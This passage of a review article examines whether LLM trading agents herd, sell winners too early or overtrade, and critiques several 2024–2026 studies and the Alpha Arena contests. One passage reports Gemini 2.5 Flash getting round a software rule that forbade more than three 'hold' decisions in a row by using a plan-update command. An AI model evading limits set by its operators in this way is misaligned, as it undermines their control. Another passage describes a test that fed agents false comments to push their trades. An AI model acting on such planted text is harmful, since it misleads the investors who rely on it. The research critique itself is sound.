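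These results suggest that the better models of 2024, at least, follow textbook advice, but the prompt made the right answer easy to find. It included the buy-back price of 14 and a warning that anyone who paid more might lose money. The comparison with human traders is fair because they received matching instructions, but investors in real shares aren't told what the shares are worth.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) used a market in which the agents had to work out the asset's value themselves. Six agents forecast the next price, and the current price was largely determined by their average forecast plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a mistake shared by all the agents produces a price close to their forecast. The agents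 knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the exact formula.

The 15 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, ranged from pricing the asset steadily at 60 to producing bubbles like those people produce. Some advanced models priced the asset correctly when trading with copies of themselves but began to follow trends when trading with trend-followers. This favours context as an explanation, because other traders' prices changed the models' strategy. Following the trend could earn a model more, so the change was not necessarily a mistake, though it could also make prices more volatile.

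In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite as arbitrageurs, who profit by closing gaps between an asset's price and its value. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The price stayed closer to the value as agents replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random.

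The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. In markets of only LLM agents, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times those of the random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of the Gemini model's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Following the information in front of them had made the agents trade well, and it now made them trade badly. This is strong evidence that context affects how agents trade, although part of the effect may be obedience, because the comments also told the agents what to do.

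Ross and colleagues also compared seven models across 64 trading scenarios. More capable models traded more similarly, even after the researchers removed their shared response to the gap between price and value. The models could have inherited this similarity from overlapping training data, but similar RLHF could also explain it. The evidence is also weak, because the 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models.

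### Following the crowd

Private investors often copy one another, which economists call herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) took a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals and repeated it with four models from 2024 or early 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Participants traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal about its value that was right 70% of the time, and could see what earlier traders had done.

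In the simpler version, the price already reflected the earlier trades, so the best policy was to follow one's own signal. The models followed this policy fully in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other version, the price reacted too slowly to earlier trades, so copying them was sometimes profitable. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. They never copied the earlier trades, although doing so would have been profitable in about 37% of decisions.

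In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a bad signal, calculated that the asset was worth 30, and chose to sell. With the earlier trades included, the correct value was 83, so it should have bought. This time the mistake was visible in the model's stated reasoning: it multiplied 100 by the chance of success, as in the standard exercise, and left out the earlier trades.

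Textbook advice fits this behaviour best, but instructions also strongly affected it. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on making optimal decisions, the models herded profitably in 47% of decisions. Role labels had odder effects. In the simpler version, agents labelled "human" followed their signals 90% of the time, while those labelled "rational" did so only 59% of the time.

The best evidence for inheritance in this experiment comes from swapping the colours of the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals almost every time. With the colours swapped, they did so 51% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good. The models had evidently learned what red and green usually mean, and the association sometimes overrode the instructions. The professionals never faced the swapped colours, so it isn't clear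 whether people would have done better.

### Older and newer models

Bini and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more human-like, but they tested no models released after 2024. Evidence from newer models is mixed. In Zheng's experiment, pictures affected the GPT-5.4 models much less than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so newer models may be harder to distract. But in Ross and colleagues' market, the false comments harmed the trades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 most, although it was the most capable of the three models on general benchmarks. None of these experiments included GPT-6 or Opus 4.8, which Robinhood's in-app agent offers.

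## Do LLM agents sell winners too early and keep losers too long?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. In some, LLMs sold winning shares far more readily than losing ones, in another they seemed to have almost no preference, and in another they sold their losers first. The best-documented experiments that found the human pattern of selling winners more readily didn't vary the purchase price on its own. Shares at a gain had also risen in price or become overvalued, and either could be a reason to sell.

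### Forced to buy or sell

Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) report the most lopsided results in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*. They told a model that it had bought 10 shares at 300 and held 30,000 in cash. They then drew a new price at random, up to about 495 for a gain or down to about 182 for a loss, and asked for one order. GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 runs when the shares were at a gain and a record high, and in 10 when they were at a loss and a record low. A small Qwen model sold in 86 and 7 runs, respectively.

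People mostly hold losing shares, but the answer format offered only buying or selling and the prompt discouraged orders of zero, so the models bought more of their losers. The prompt also told them to behave as an investor and explain their emotions. It asked for a balanced portfolio too, but that gave them little reason to sell, since the shares never made up more than about 14% of the account.

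The bigger problem is that the purchase price was 300 in every run and only the market price changed. A model following the rule "buy low, sell high" would have placed much the same orders whatever it had paid. Recent prices also seem to have mattered in their own right. When the shares were at a gain, GPT-4o sold 85 times if they had fallen from a higher peak and 97 times if they had not. Hashimoto and colleagues interpret the peak as a second reference point, so that a share in profit can also feel like a loss, but a habit of selling at record highs would explain the result just as well.

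*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) cites *Naming the Bias* (D. Pavlov, 2026) as evidence that frontier models (the most capable available) show a disposition effect when asked which of two holdings to sell, a winner or a loser. This question fits the situation of an investor who needs cash and has to sell something. The answers can't show how often a model would sell either holding if it were free to wait.

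### A score on two scales

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the models they tested have almost no disposition effect. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 simulated investors for each of six profiles. Under the baseline profile, the disposition score was 0.06 for both GPT models, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.00 for Claude. Yee and Koh compare these scores with a human benchmark of 1.60.

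The models' score of 0.06 can't be compared with the human benchmark, which is the proportion of gains realised divided by the proportion of losses realised (PGR ÷ PLR). An investor with no preference scores 1 on that ratio, not 0. A ratio of 0.06 would mean that the models sold losers about 17 times as readily as winners, the reverse of the usual investor mistake.

The score may instead be PGR minus PLR, in which case zero does mean no preference. But then 0.06 is close to the gap of 0.05 that Odean found among American investors. The same score could mean that the models were far more likely to sell losers than winners, or that they were about as biased toward selling winners as human investors. Yee and Koh have published their raw responses, so other researchers could recalculate the score. They also report that the results for this measure were inconsistent when they split the data in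 half.

Their baseline wasn't neutral either, because it described an analytical investor who decides by expected values and updates beliefs correctly. A low score could therefore partly reflect the model following that description.

Yee and Koh also wrote ten scenarios to check whether the models considered the details of a sale. In one, the model must sell either a share that has fallen from $100 to $85 or one that has risen from $100 to $115. Both have the same prospects, but selling the loser is the right choice because it saves $0.45 a share in tax. The models passed between 65% and 88% of the scenarios. These pass rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper prints three of the scenarios, including this one, and in the other two the right answer is to sell a winner. A model with a strong disposition effect would choose the correct sale in both, though it would also have to give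 a suitable reason to pass.

### When a gain means an overpriced share

Agents that trade freely offer a more realistic test. Ouyang and Sui ran markets with 14 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Each market had either 20 copies of one model or 24 agents split between two models. The rules were much the same as those used by Henning and colleagues, with a share always worth 14 units of cash. Every agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods after three practice rounds. In each period, the agents submitted orders, and all trades took place at a single market-clearing price.

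To look for a disposition effect, Ouyang and Sui estimated an equation of this form:

Sell = *β* × Gain + *γ* × Forecast + fixed effects

"Sell" is 1 if an agent's sell orders exceeded its buy orders in that period, and 0 otherwise. "Gain" is 1 if the last market price was above the average price the agent had paid. *β* is therefore how much a gain changes the chance that the agent is a net seller. "Forecast" is the average of the agent's own price forecasts, and only some versions of the regression include it. Fixed effects remove average differences between agents, periods or runs of the market.

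The estimates of *β*, in percentage points, were:

| Fixed effects | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Agents, periods and market runs | 3.9 | 3.3 |

All four are statistically significant, although the 1.6 only barely is. Agents that forecast higher prices were less likely to sell. Because gains still affected selling after controlling for forecasts, Ouyang and Sui conclude that the agents were anchored to their purchase prices and had reproduced a human error.

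The conclusion doesn't follow, because of how the researchers defined a gain. The agents never paid for their first four shares, so the researchers assigned those shares a purchase price of 14. Until an agent buys more, its shares show a "gain" whenever the market price is above 14, which is also when they are overpriced. Suppose the price is 18. Keeping a share brings in an average dividend of 0.7 per period, and 14 when the researchers buy it back at the end. Selling it brings in 18 immediately, which then earns 5% interest, or 0.9 per period. A rational trader who ignored purchase prices would therefore also be more inclined to sell at a gain than at a loss.

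Later purchases only partly separate the two. If an agent adds two shares at 17, its average purchase price rises to 15, so any gain still means that the shares are overpriced. If it instead adds four at 10, its average falls to 12. At a price of 13, it then has a gain on shares that are cheap, and selling them would be a mistake. Such cases could reveal a real disposition effect, but the equation pools them with all the others.

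None of the paper's tables controls for the gap between the price and 14 when estimating the effect of a gain. The forecasts don't account for this gap, because an agent that expects the price to stay at 18 should still sell for the extra interest. The fixed effects adjust for what usually happens in a given period and for the average conditions in each market run, but not for the price in a particular period of a particular run.

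Two other details make it less likely that the agents were reacting to their purchase price. The prompt template in the paper's appendix lists the agent's cash, number of shares, recent trades and recent market prices, but not the average price it has paid, so an agent could consider that price only if it worked it out or kept it in its notes. The estimates also pool all the models, although the paper describes the effect as present in every one. When DeepSeek V3 agents traded with one another, the price hardly ever left 14, so there were almost no gains or losses to study. Much of the evidence must therefore come from markets with bubbles, where gains and overpricing tend to occur together.

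Ouyang and Sui could test their explanation with their existing data by comparing agents in the same market and period. These agents face the same price and true value, but some paid more for their shares than others. If the agents with gains still sold more after controlling for their share and cash holdings, the case for a disposition effect would be much stronger.

The experiment is better evidence on bubbles. Across all the markets, the average price rose above 14 and then fell back. The typical gap from 14 was more than 10 units for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model from the same family. When Ouyang and Sui changed every agent's prompt to encourage buying overpriced shares for resale, what appears to be the average price rose from about 17 to 22. Discouraging it lowered the price to 15.4. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged the disposition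 effect made no clear difference to prices, and the paper doesn't report whether they changed which shares agents sold.

### Agents that cut their losses

In a conference presentation, *Too Smart to be Human*, Garcia (2026) found the reverse of the disposition effect. The study simulated 252 trading days, about a year, with agents that followed six investor personas. Across 3,859 trades, the agents behaved as if they had a stop-loss rule, selling a holding once it had fallen by a certain amount.

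Garcia's explanation is that training text contains more advice about what investors should do than descriptions of what they do. "Cut your losses" is common advice, but a stop-loss rule can depend on the purchase price just as much as the disposition effect does. An agent that sells a share because it is 10% below what it paid has the opposite habit to most investors, but that habit isn't rational either, because the purchase price has no bearing on the share's future.

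Garcia also tested what happens when a share suddenly attracts attention. People tend to buy such shares, but his agents bought 45% less. He attributes this mainly to scepticism about hype, but the agents' trading costs also rose by 15 basis points. Agents with a persona that follows social trends mentioned the cost in 61% of their explanations for holding. Their buying barely changed overall, while the dividend-seeking persona's chance of buying fell by almost 10 percentage points. It isn't clear how much of the 45% drop is due to scepticism, because there was no version of the test in which attention rose and costs stayed the same. The burst of attention didn't change how agents sold winners and losers.

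Some of the newest models may have a simpler problem, in that they rarely recommend selling anything. Zhang recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks from February to November 2026. Only 1.8% of Claude's buy-or-sell calls were to sell, compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. Even after the market had fallen, all three recommended buying in 95.6% of the cases where they each made a call on the same stock. An investor who followed Claude's calls would have kept nearly all their winners as well as nearly all their losers. This isn't a disposition effect, though it would look like one in a study that counted only unsold losers.

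### Loss aversion on request

If loss aversion causes the disposition effect, making a model more averse to losses should also make it keep more losers. Yee and Koh measured loss aversion by offering models a bet with an even chance of winning some amount or losing $100. The score is the smallest win the model accepts divided by $100, so a model that requires a possible win of $200 scores 2. People typically score about 2.25. Under the rational profile, scores ranged from 1.12 for GPT-4o mini to 1.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

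A profile of an investor who finds losses especially painful raised GPT-4o mini's score to 3.00, well above the human figure. The highest disposition score from any profile was only 0.21. Yee and Koh call this a failure to reach human levels and suggest that models lack emotional attachment to their holdings. But if the score is PGR minus PLR, 0.21 is about the same as the 20-point gap among the Italian investors described earlier.

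Simulated investors with higher loss aversion tended to have higher disposition scores (a correlation of 0.42). Yee and Koh take this as evidence of a common underlying trait. But the correlation covers all six profiles, so a sentence about painful losses in a profile could have raised both scores without any such trait.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, studied whether agents stick with a losing trading style, rather than a losing stock. Their 32 agents traded five large American stocks at 2024 prices, using either price patterns or company accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent decided whether to switch to the other style. Li and colleagues predicted that the half of the agents with a loss-averse persona would be more likely to keep their style after a bad spell. The researchers' score was higher when an agent kept its style even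 though its return was lower than in the previous ten days.

All four models fitted the prediction. If one picks a loss-averse GPT-4o mini agent and one of the others at random, the loss-averse agent has the higher score 84% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models the figure was between 76% and 79%. Other personas worked less well:

- Agents told to follow the crowd did so reliably only with Qwen.
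- Agents told to care about the other style's better returns responded reliably only with GPT-4o mini.
- Agents told to watch for mispriced shares didn't switch as predicted with any model.

Both of the isolated successes were narrow (p = 0.04), and in 16 tests of this kind about one would succeed by chance.

So a prompt can make an agent act as if it were loss-averse, but the study provides little evidence about agents without such a prompt. Li and colleagues removed the personas in a further run and found no difference between the two groups. That result was expected whether or not the model was loss-averse without them, because the agents were identical and had been assigned to the groups at random. The score also measures trading styles, and an agent can keep its style while selling every losing share it owns.

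### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model did | Role in the prompt | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Placed one order, buy or sell | An investor, asked to describe emotions | Sold winners, bought more losers | Only the market price changed |
| Yee and Koh | Answered portfolio questions | Six profiles, one of them rational | Almost no effect | Score and benchmark seem to use different scales |
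| Ouyang and Sui | Traded freely for 20 periods | A rational profit-maximiser | Sold more at a gain | A gain often meant an overpriced share |
| Garcia | Traded for 252 simulated days | Six investor personas | Cut losses | Purchase price not separated from price falls |
| Li and colleagues | Chose whether to change trading style | Loss-averse or neutral | Loss-averse agents stayed put | Measured styles, not sales of shares |

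The choice of model can't fully explain the different results, because the first three of these studies all included GPT-4o. It sold almost every winner in one and had a disposition score close to zero in another. The agents' roles don't fully explain the difference either. Ouyang and Sui told their agents to be rational, as Yee and Koh did in their baseline, but the two studies reported opposite results.

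The task and the measure probably matter more. When a model must place an order, the gain or loss may be the most obvious basis for it. The format of a question can also reverse a model's apparent preference. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports 25,920 calls to four 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models tended to pick the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. An agent might likewise sell a winner when asked to choose between two shares but behave differently when setting its own prices.

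The disposition effect may still depend partly on the kind of model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the same way whether a gamble was described in terms of gains or losses, while conversational models did not. Labelling a holding as a gain or a loss is a similar change of description, so agents that run on reasoning models may be less prone to the disposition effect than GPT-4o. However, the finding that Zhang attributes to Pavlov suggests that frontier models aren't free of it.

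### Changing only the purchase price

A cleaner test would vary only the purchase price. Suppose an agent owns equal amounts of shares A and B, which both trade at $100 and have the same price chart and prospects. In the first version, the agent bought A at $80 and B at $120. In the second, it bought A at $120 and B at $80. Researchers would run each version many times and ask the agent which share to sell.

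An agent that ignores purchase prices will sell A equally often in both versions. If it sells A in 80% of runs when A is the winner and in 60% when A is the loser, the purchase price has shifted its choice by 20 percentage points. The agent also leans towards selling A for some other reason, perhaps because A comes first in the list, but that preference cancels out when the two versions are compared. Selling A more often when it is the loser would indicate a stop-loss habit like the one Garcia reports.

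For a fair comparison, the account should be tax-free, because tax can be a good reason to sell the loser. Both holdings should also have the same peak price since purchase, because Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues (2025) found that people selling shares and houses also judge gains and losses against that peak. The shared price chart should therefore pass through $80 and $120 before it reaches its peak. The $80 purchase should come first in half of the runs and the $120 purchase in the other half, so that the time held doesn't affect the result.

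More runs let the test detect smaller effects. With 400 runs of each version and choices split about evenly, the margin of error is roughly seven percentage points. The test would easily detect a gap like the one Hashimoto and colleagues found with GPT-4o, but it could miss an effect of five points, the largest of Ouyang and Sui's estimates. With 1,600 runs of each version, the margin falls to about three and a half points.

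Researchers could run the same test on an agent that trades freely. They would save the agent's full input at one moment, including its notes, change only the recorded purchase prices, and let it buy, sell or do nothing. A third version could leave out the purchase prices. If the disposition effect disappeared in that version, a broker could reduce it by not showing the agent what the customer paid, except when a sale has tax consequences.

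The swap shows whether the purchase price affects a sale, but not how much money the habit loses, because both shares have the same prospects. The economists Martin Weber and Colin Camerer devised a task in 1998 that can measure this loss. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, the registration of a 2025 trial, describes the task. Each share has its own fixed chance of rising in every round, which the investor doesn't know. A share that has risen often is therefore more likely to have a high chance of rising, and expecting it to fall back is a mistake. An agent that sells its winners in this market gives up expected profit, and researchers can calculate how much.

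## Do LLM agents trade too much?

Some LLM agents complete dozens of trades a day, and fees have taken more than a tenth of an account in under three weeks. It is harder to establish that these agents would have earned more by trading less, because most of the evidence comes from short contests in which each model traded a single account.

### The cost of a round trip

Suppose an agent loses 0.10% of the value of every order to commission and the gap between buying and selling prices. Buying something and later selling it then costs 0.20%. An agent that does this with its whole account once a week pays 52 × 0.20%, or about 10.4% of the account a year.

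The agent can earn this back if it forecasts well enough. If a share typically rises or falls by 1% in a day, an agent that predicts the direction correctly with probability *p* makes (2*p* − 1) × 1% per trade on average, before costs. It therefore needs *p* = 60% to cover the 0.20% cost. Price moves grow roughly with the square root of time, so an agent that trades less often can break even with less skill.

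| One round trip every | Fees in a year | What is left of $10,000 if prices never move | Share of forecasts that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 2.4% | $9,763 | 52.2% |
| Week | 10.4% | $9,012 | 54.5% |
| Trading day | 50.4% | $6,040 | 60% |

Zhang checked models' daily buy and sell calls on large American stocks against prices about a month later. Claude was right 54% of the time and DeepSeek 56%. At these costs, that accuracy would be enough for monthly trading but well short of what daily trading would require, even if the models could forecast a day ahead as well as a month ahead.

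A coin that typically moves 2% in a day moves only about 0.09% in three minutes, so an agent that bought and sold within three minutes would lose money at these costs even if every forecast were right.

Leverage multiplies gains and fees alike, so it doesn't change how accurate an agent needs to be, but it makes mistakes more expensive. At ten times leverage, a 0.20% round-trip fee costs 2% of the money staked.

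To judge whether an LLM agent trades too much, researchers need to know the size of its trades as well as the number, its return before and after costs, and what the account would have earned with fewer trades. If a round trip costs 0.2% of the amount traded, an agent with a $10,000 account pays $40 in total for 200 round trips of $100 each, but $1,600 for 40 leveraged round trips of $20,000 each. High costs alone don't prove overtrading, since the trades may have earned more than they cost.

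### Alpha Arena's first season

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, run by the American research lab Nof1. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. In the set-up described in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models traded perpetual futures on six coins. These contracts track a coin's price and have no expiry date. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news, and could open a position, close one or hold. Its only goal was to maximise profit, and its instructions included details of expected fees.

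For example, on 19 October Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000, a position worth $67,000 in an account worth about $10,300. It set a target of $111,000 and a lower price at which it would sell to limit its loss. Over the next 16 hours, the software prompted Claude for a decision 443 times, and Claude kept the position each time. The position was sold when the price reached the target. At that price, the profit would be about $1,840 before fees. At the 0.10% rate used above, fees for buying and selling would have been about $136, or 1.3% of the account.

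Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports that over the 17-day contest, Qwen made $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, while Claude lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and GPT-5 $6,267. Claude completed only 38 trades and Gemini 238, but the fees reported in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* don't support the conclusion that frequent trading caused Gemini's loss.

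| | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades | 43 | 238 |
| Total fees | $1,654 | $1,331 |
| Average fee per trade | $38 | $6 |
| Final profit or loss | +$2,232 | −$5,671 |
| Profit or loss with fees added back | +$3,886 | −$4,340 |

Qwen made fewer than a fifth as many trades as Gemini but paid the highest fees of the six models because its positions were much larger. If the two paid similar rates, Qwen's turnover was about a quarter higher than Gemini's. Gemini would have lost 43% of its money even without fees, so bad bets caused far more of its loss than fees did. Gemini may still have overtraded, in the sense that it would have lost less by making fewer bad bets, but the same could be true of any losing account.

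Overtrading was clearer in early trial runs before the contest, when Nof1 found that agents traded too often and took tiny gains that fees then erased. Nof1 then required an exit plan for every trade, encouraged fewer and larger positions, allowed leverage, and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. It presents these changes as having eased the problem, but it made them all together and gives no figures for fees before and after, so it isn't clear which of them helped. Larger positions and leverage also raise fees, as Qwen's bill shows.

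The returns are weak evidence of any model's ability. An account with positions worth five times its value, in coins that move 2% a day, gains or loses about 10% on a typical day. Over 17 days, luck alone would typically move it by about 41% in either direction (10% × √17), and Qwen's 22% gain is well within that range. All six accounts also traded the same coins in the same weeks, and a different period could have produced a different winner. Nof1 does not claim to have found the best trading model and acknowledges that rankings changed between its trial runs.

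Trading habits seemed steadier. Gemini consistently traded the most in those runs, and Grok 4 typically traded the least. Results from the next season suggest that these habits can depend heavily on the market and the prompt.

### From 43 trades to 1,418

Nof1 ran what it called Season 1.5 from 20 November 2025 to early December. Eight models traded tokens that track large American technology shares and the Nasdaq-100 index. An article on the Chinese portal Sina, 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), reports the results. Each model received four separate accounts of $10,000, with a different set of instructions for each:

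- a baseline version
- "Monk Mode", with stricter risk limits
- "Situational Awareness", in which models could see their rivals' results
- "Max Leverage"

Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and together the accounts lost about a third of their value. In the version with visible rankings, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and gained 34.6%. Under the same instructions, Qwen made 1,418 trades, or roughly 100 a day, after making 43 in the entire first season. If each had been a round trip with the whole account and a 0.20% fee, fees would have taken about 94% of the account, so the size of Qwen's trades matters as much here as in the first season.

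The market, the software and the prompt all changed between seasons, so we can't attribute the jump to any one of them. Still, the jump means "Qwen trades rarely" was a poor description of the model.

*Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project on the contest, reports that the Monk Mode prompt discouraged frequent trading, emphasised preserving capital and set thresholds for risk. Even if agents clearly traded less in Monk Mode, we could not tell how much of the fall came from the instruction to trade less.

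As of late November 2026, Season 2 had not begun. Nof1 plans to enter its own model, run the contest for longer and add comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding. Those comparisons would help a good deal, because the contest currently has no inactive account to compare with the active ones. According to Sina, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, has concluded that giving an LLM money to trade on its own does not yet work.

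Other contests have also produced heavy trading and poor results. *Testing AI in the Real World*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, describes a six-week live test in which DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, or at least 24 a day. The researchers did not prescribe a strategy. DeepSeek finished last with a loss of 15.1%, and Claude also lost substantially. ThinkAdvisor (2026) lists trading too often among the models' common faults, and cites a count by the blog Flat Circle in which the median model made money in only two of 11 contests. But Gemini's first season is a reason not to blame such losses on trading costs without seeing the returns before fees.

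### Reversing a trade minutes later

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that models choosing directly between buying, holding and selling often reverse their decisions from one step to the next, which could produce needless trades whatever the market does. Some reversals persisted when the researchers added minimum holding periods, waiting times and the model's recent actions to the prompt. The models also produced different sequences of trades from identical data, even at the setting that is supposed to make their output repeatable.

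Part of the explanation is that a small change in price can flip a model's decision from buy to sell. Suppose a model buys when an indicator is above 50 and sells when it is below 50. If the indicator reads 50.4, 49.8, 50.2 and 49.7 on successive calls, the model buys, sells, buys and sells again. If each order costs 0.10% of the account, the four orders cost about 0.4%. A rule to buy above 55 and sell below 45 would have produced no trades.

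Zhang and colleagues also blame the models' lack of memory, since each decision is a fresh judgement of the latest data. That can't be the only cause, because in Alpha Arena the software gave Claude its position and exit plan on each of 443 calls, and Claude held its bitcoin throughout. A good record of the plan may do more to prevent reversals than a general instruction to wait.

The researchers' own remedy is to have the model write its strategy as code, which ordinary software then runs. Their benchmark contains 903 requests for such strategies, and they test the results on daily prices for seven assets. The code makes the same trades each time it runs on the same data and can keep track of its holdings. A model can still write a rule that trades too often, but a developer can count the trades and subtract their costs before risking any money.

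A high trade count may or may not reflect on the model, depending on the request. The simplest requests give the model exact rules to translate, so the person who wrote the rules determines the number of trades. The most open-ended requests state only an aim and leave the rules to the model. Daily prices also limit how often any of these strategies can trade, so comparing their counts with those of an agent that makes a decision every three minutes would be unfair.

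These reversals cost the same as a confident day trader's overtrading, but the problem is different. A model that buys at 50.4 and sells at 49.8 is nearly neutral both times, whereas the day trader acts too often on a strong opinion.

### Differences between providers

*Provider-dependent behavioral asymmetries in LLM trading agents* (F. Cataneo, 2026) examines agents trading Brazilian shares. Zhang summarises it as finding that behaviour differed between companies' models, with the strongest evidence for how often they traded. One might expect the models to trade about equally often if they had all learned to overtrade from the same human writing. The finding doesn't establish that the most active agents traded too much, since the least active may have traded too little, but it suggests that an investor's trading costs could depend on which company's model they choose.

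Ranking agents by their number of buy and sell calls can be misleading. In Zhang's records, Claude made 1,109 such calls and DeepSeek made 746. But Claude hardly ever recommended selling, so an investor who followed DeepSeek would probably have completed far more round trips.

### Confidence and the timing of orders

Overconfidence is the usual explanation for human overtrading. Alpha Arena offers a rough check on whether it applies to models, because each model had to attach a confidence score to its trades. Qwen routinely gave the highest scores and GPT-5 the lowest. Nof1 found no apparent link between confidence and results, and GPT-5 lost the most money. Qwen traded rarely in that season despite its confidence. It took larger positions instead, which is unsurprising because the prompt linked position size to confidence.

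A July 2026 study reports a more favourable result. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, gave models a narrower job. Someone else had already decided to buy or sell a fixed number of shares within a set time, and the model only decided how to spread the order out. The standard approach is to trade equal amounts at regular intervals. The researchers' system divides the time into *N* slots and asks the model to score each slot and state its overall confidence, *c*, from 0 to 1. Each slot then receives this share of the order:

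Share = (1 − 0.3*c*) × 1/*N* + 0.3*c* × the model's preferred share

At zero confidence, the plan is to trade equal amounts. At full confidence, 30% of the order follows the model's preferences and the rest stays evenly spread. The model can then raise or lower the amount it trades each minute by up to half.

The researchers tested the system on Shenzhen share prices from April 2026. When orders traded immediately at the available price, DeepSeek-v4-flash did 1.02 basis points better than splitting the order into equal slices (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 2.12), and GPT-5.4 did 0.52 better. DeepSeek's gain is about $1 on a $10,000 order, while the round trip in the opening example cost $20. That gain is useful to a large fund, but few private investors would save enough to make up for trading too often.

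Shen and colleagues argue that the models differed from people in two ways. For the models, higher confidence went with better results, while overconfident investors earn less. The models also tended to trade early in the window, whereas people might put a task off until the deadline. No human traders took part, so the comparison relies on earlier research into how people behave on other tasks.

The finding on confidence is also weaker than it sounds, because the formula could produce some of it. A plan with zero confidence is identical to equal slices, so it cannot beat them, and a confident plan departs from them the most. If the model's plans are good on average, the confident ones will tend to do better even if its confidence does not track which plans are good. The total to trade was also fixed in advance, so the models could not overtrade. The study is evidence that LLMs can time orders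 sensibly, but they could still place too many when they decide how much to trade.

### Schedules, profit targets and requests for action

Calling a model for a decision every few minutes gives it more chances to make a needless trade. If a model has a 0.5% chance of reversing its position for no good reason on each call, it will do so about once every 200 days when called once a day. When called every three minutes in a market that never closes, it will do so more than twice a day.

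Models don't have to act every time they are called, though. In Alpha Arena's first season, each model was called between 8,000 and 12,000 times, and even Gemini opened positions on at most about 3% of those calls. In one of Nof1's trials, the pressure to act came from the software, which forbade more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then got round the limit by using a command for updating its trading plan, and went back to holding.

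A demand for profit doesn't explain much by itself either, since every model in the first season had the same goal and they completed anywhere from 38 to 238 trades. In the version of Season 1.5 with visible rankings, where the prompt told models to aim for first place, Qwen traded nine times as often as Grok. Ambitious goals may still make all models trade more. To test this, researchers would have to give the same models a more modest goal, such as keeping pace with the market at low cost.

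It is also unclear how much it helps to tell an agent what trading costs. Alpha Arena's instructions covered fees, but Nof1 doesn't report a version that left them out. Claude mentioned keeping transaction costs down while it was holding its bitcoin, but a stated reason is weak evidence of what drove the decision. A direct test would give one model the same market data at three-minute, hourly and daily intervals, with and without the fees in its prompt, and compare its returns before and after costs.

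There is better evidence that agents trade more when the prompt tells them to act like someone who trades a lot. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) compared a simulated market of only "value investors" with one of only "aggressive investors". The aggressive agents placed significantly larger orders and had higher turnover, and prices swung more. These were older models in an artificial market, but one would expect this result from software that follows instructions. A user who asks an agent to trade aggressively, or to find an opportunity every day, may cause a model that would otherwise have held to overtrade as much as human investors do.

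## Do LLM agents take more risk after they have won?

Some LLMs bet more after a win, but no experiment has yet separated the effect of winning from the effect of having more money. Taking more risk after winning is the least tested of the three mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from gambling games, and the clearest results are about what models do after they lose.

### Six models at a slot machine

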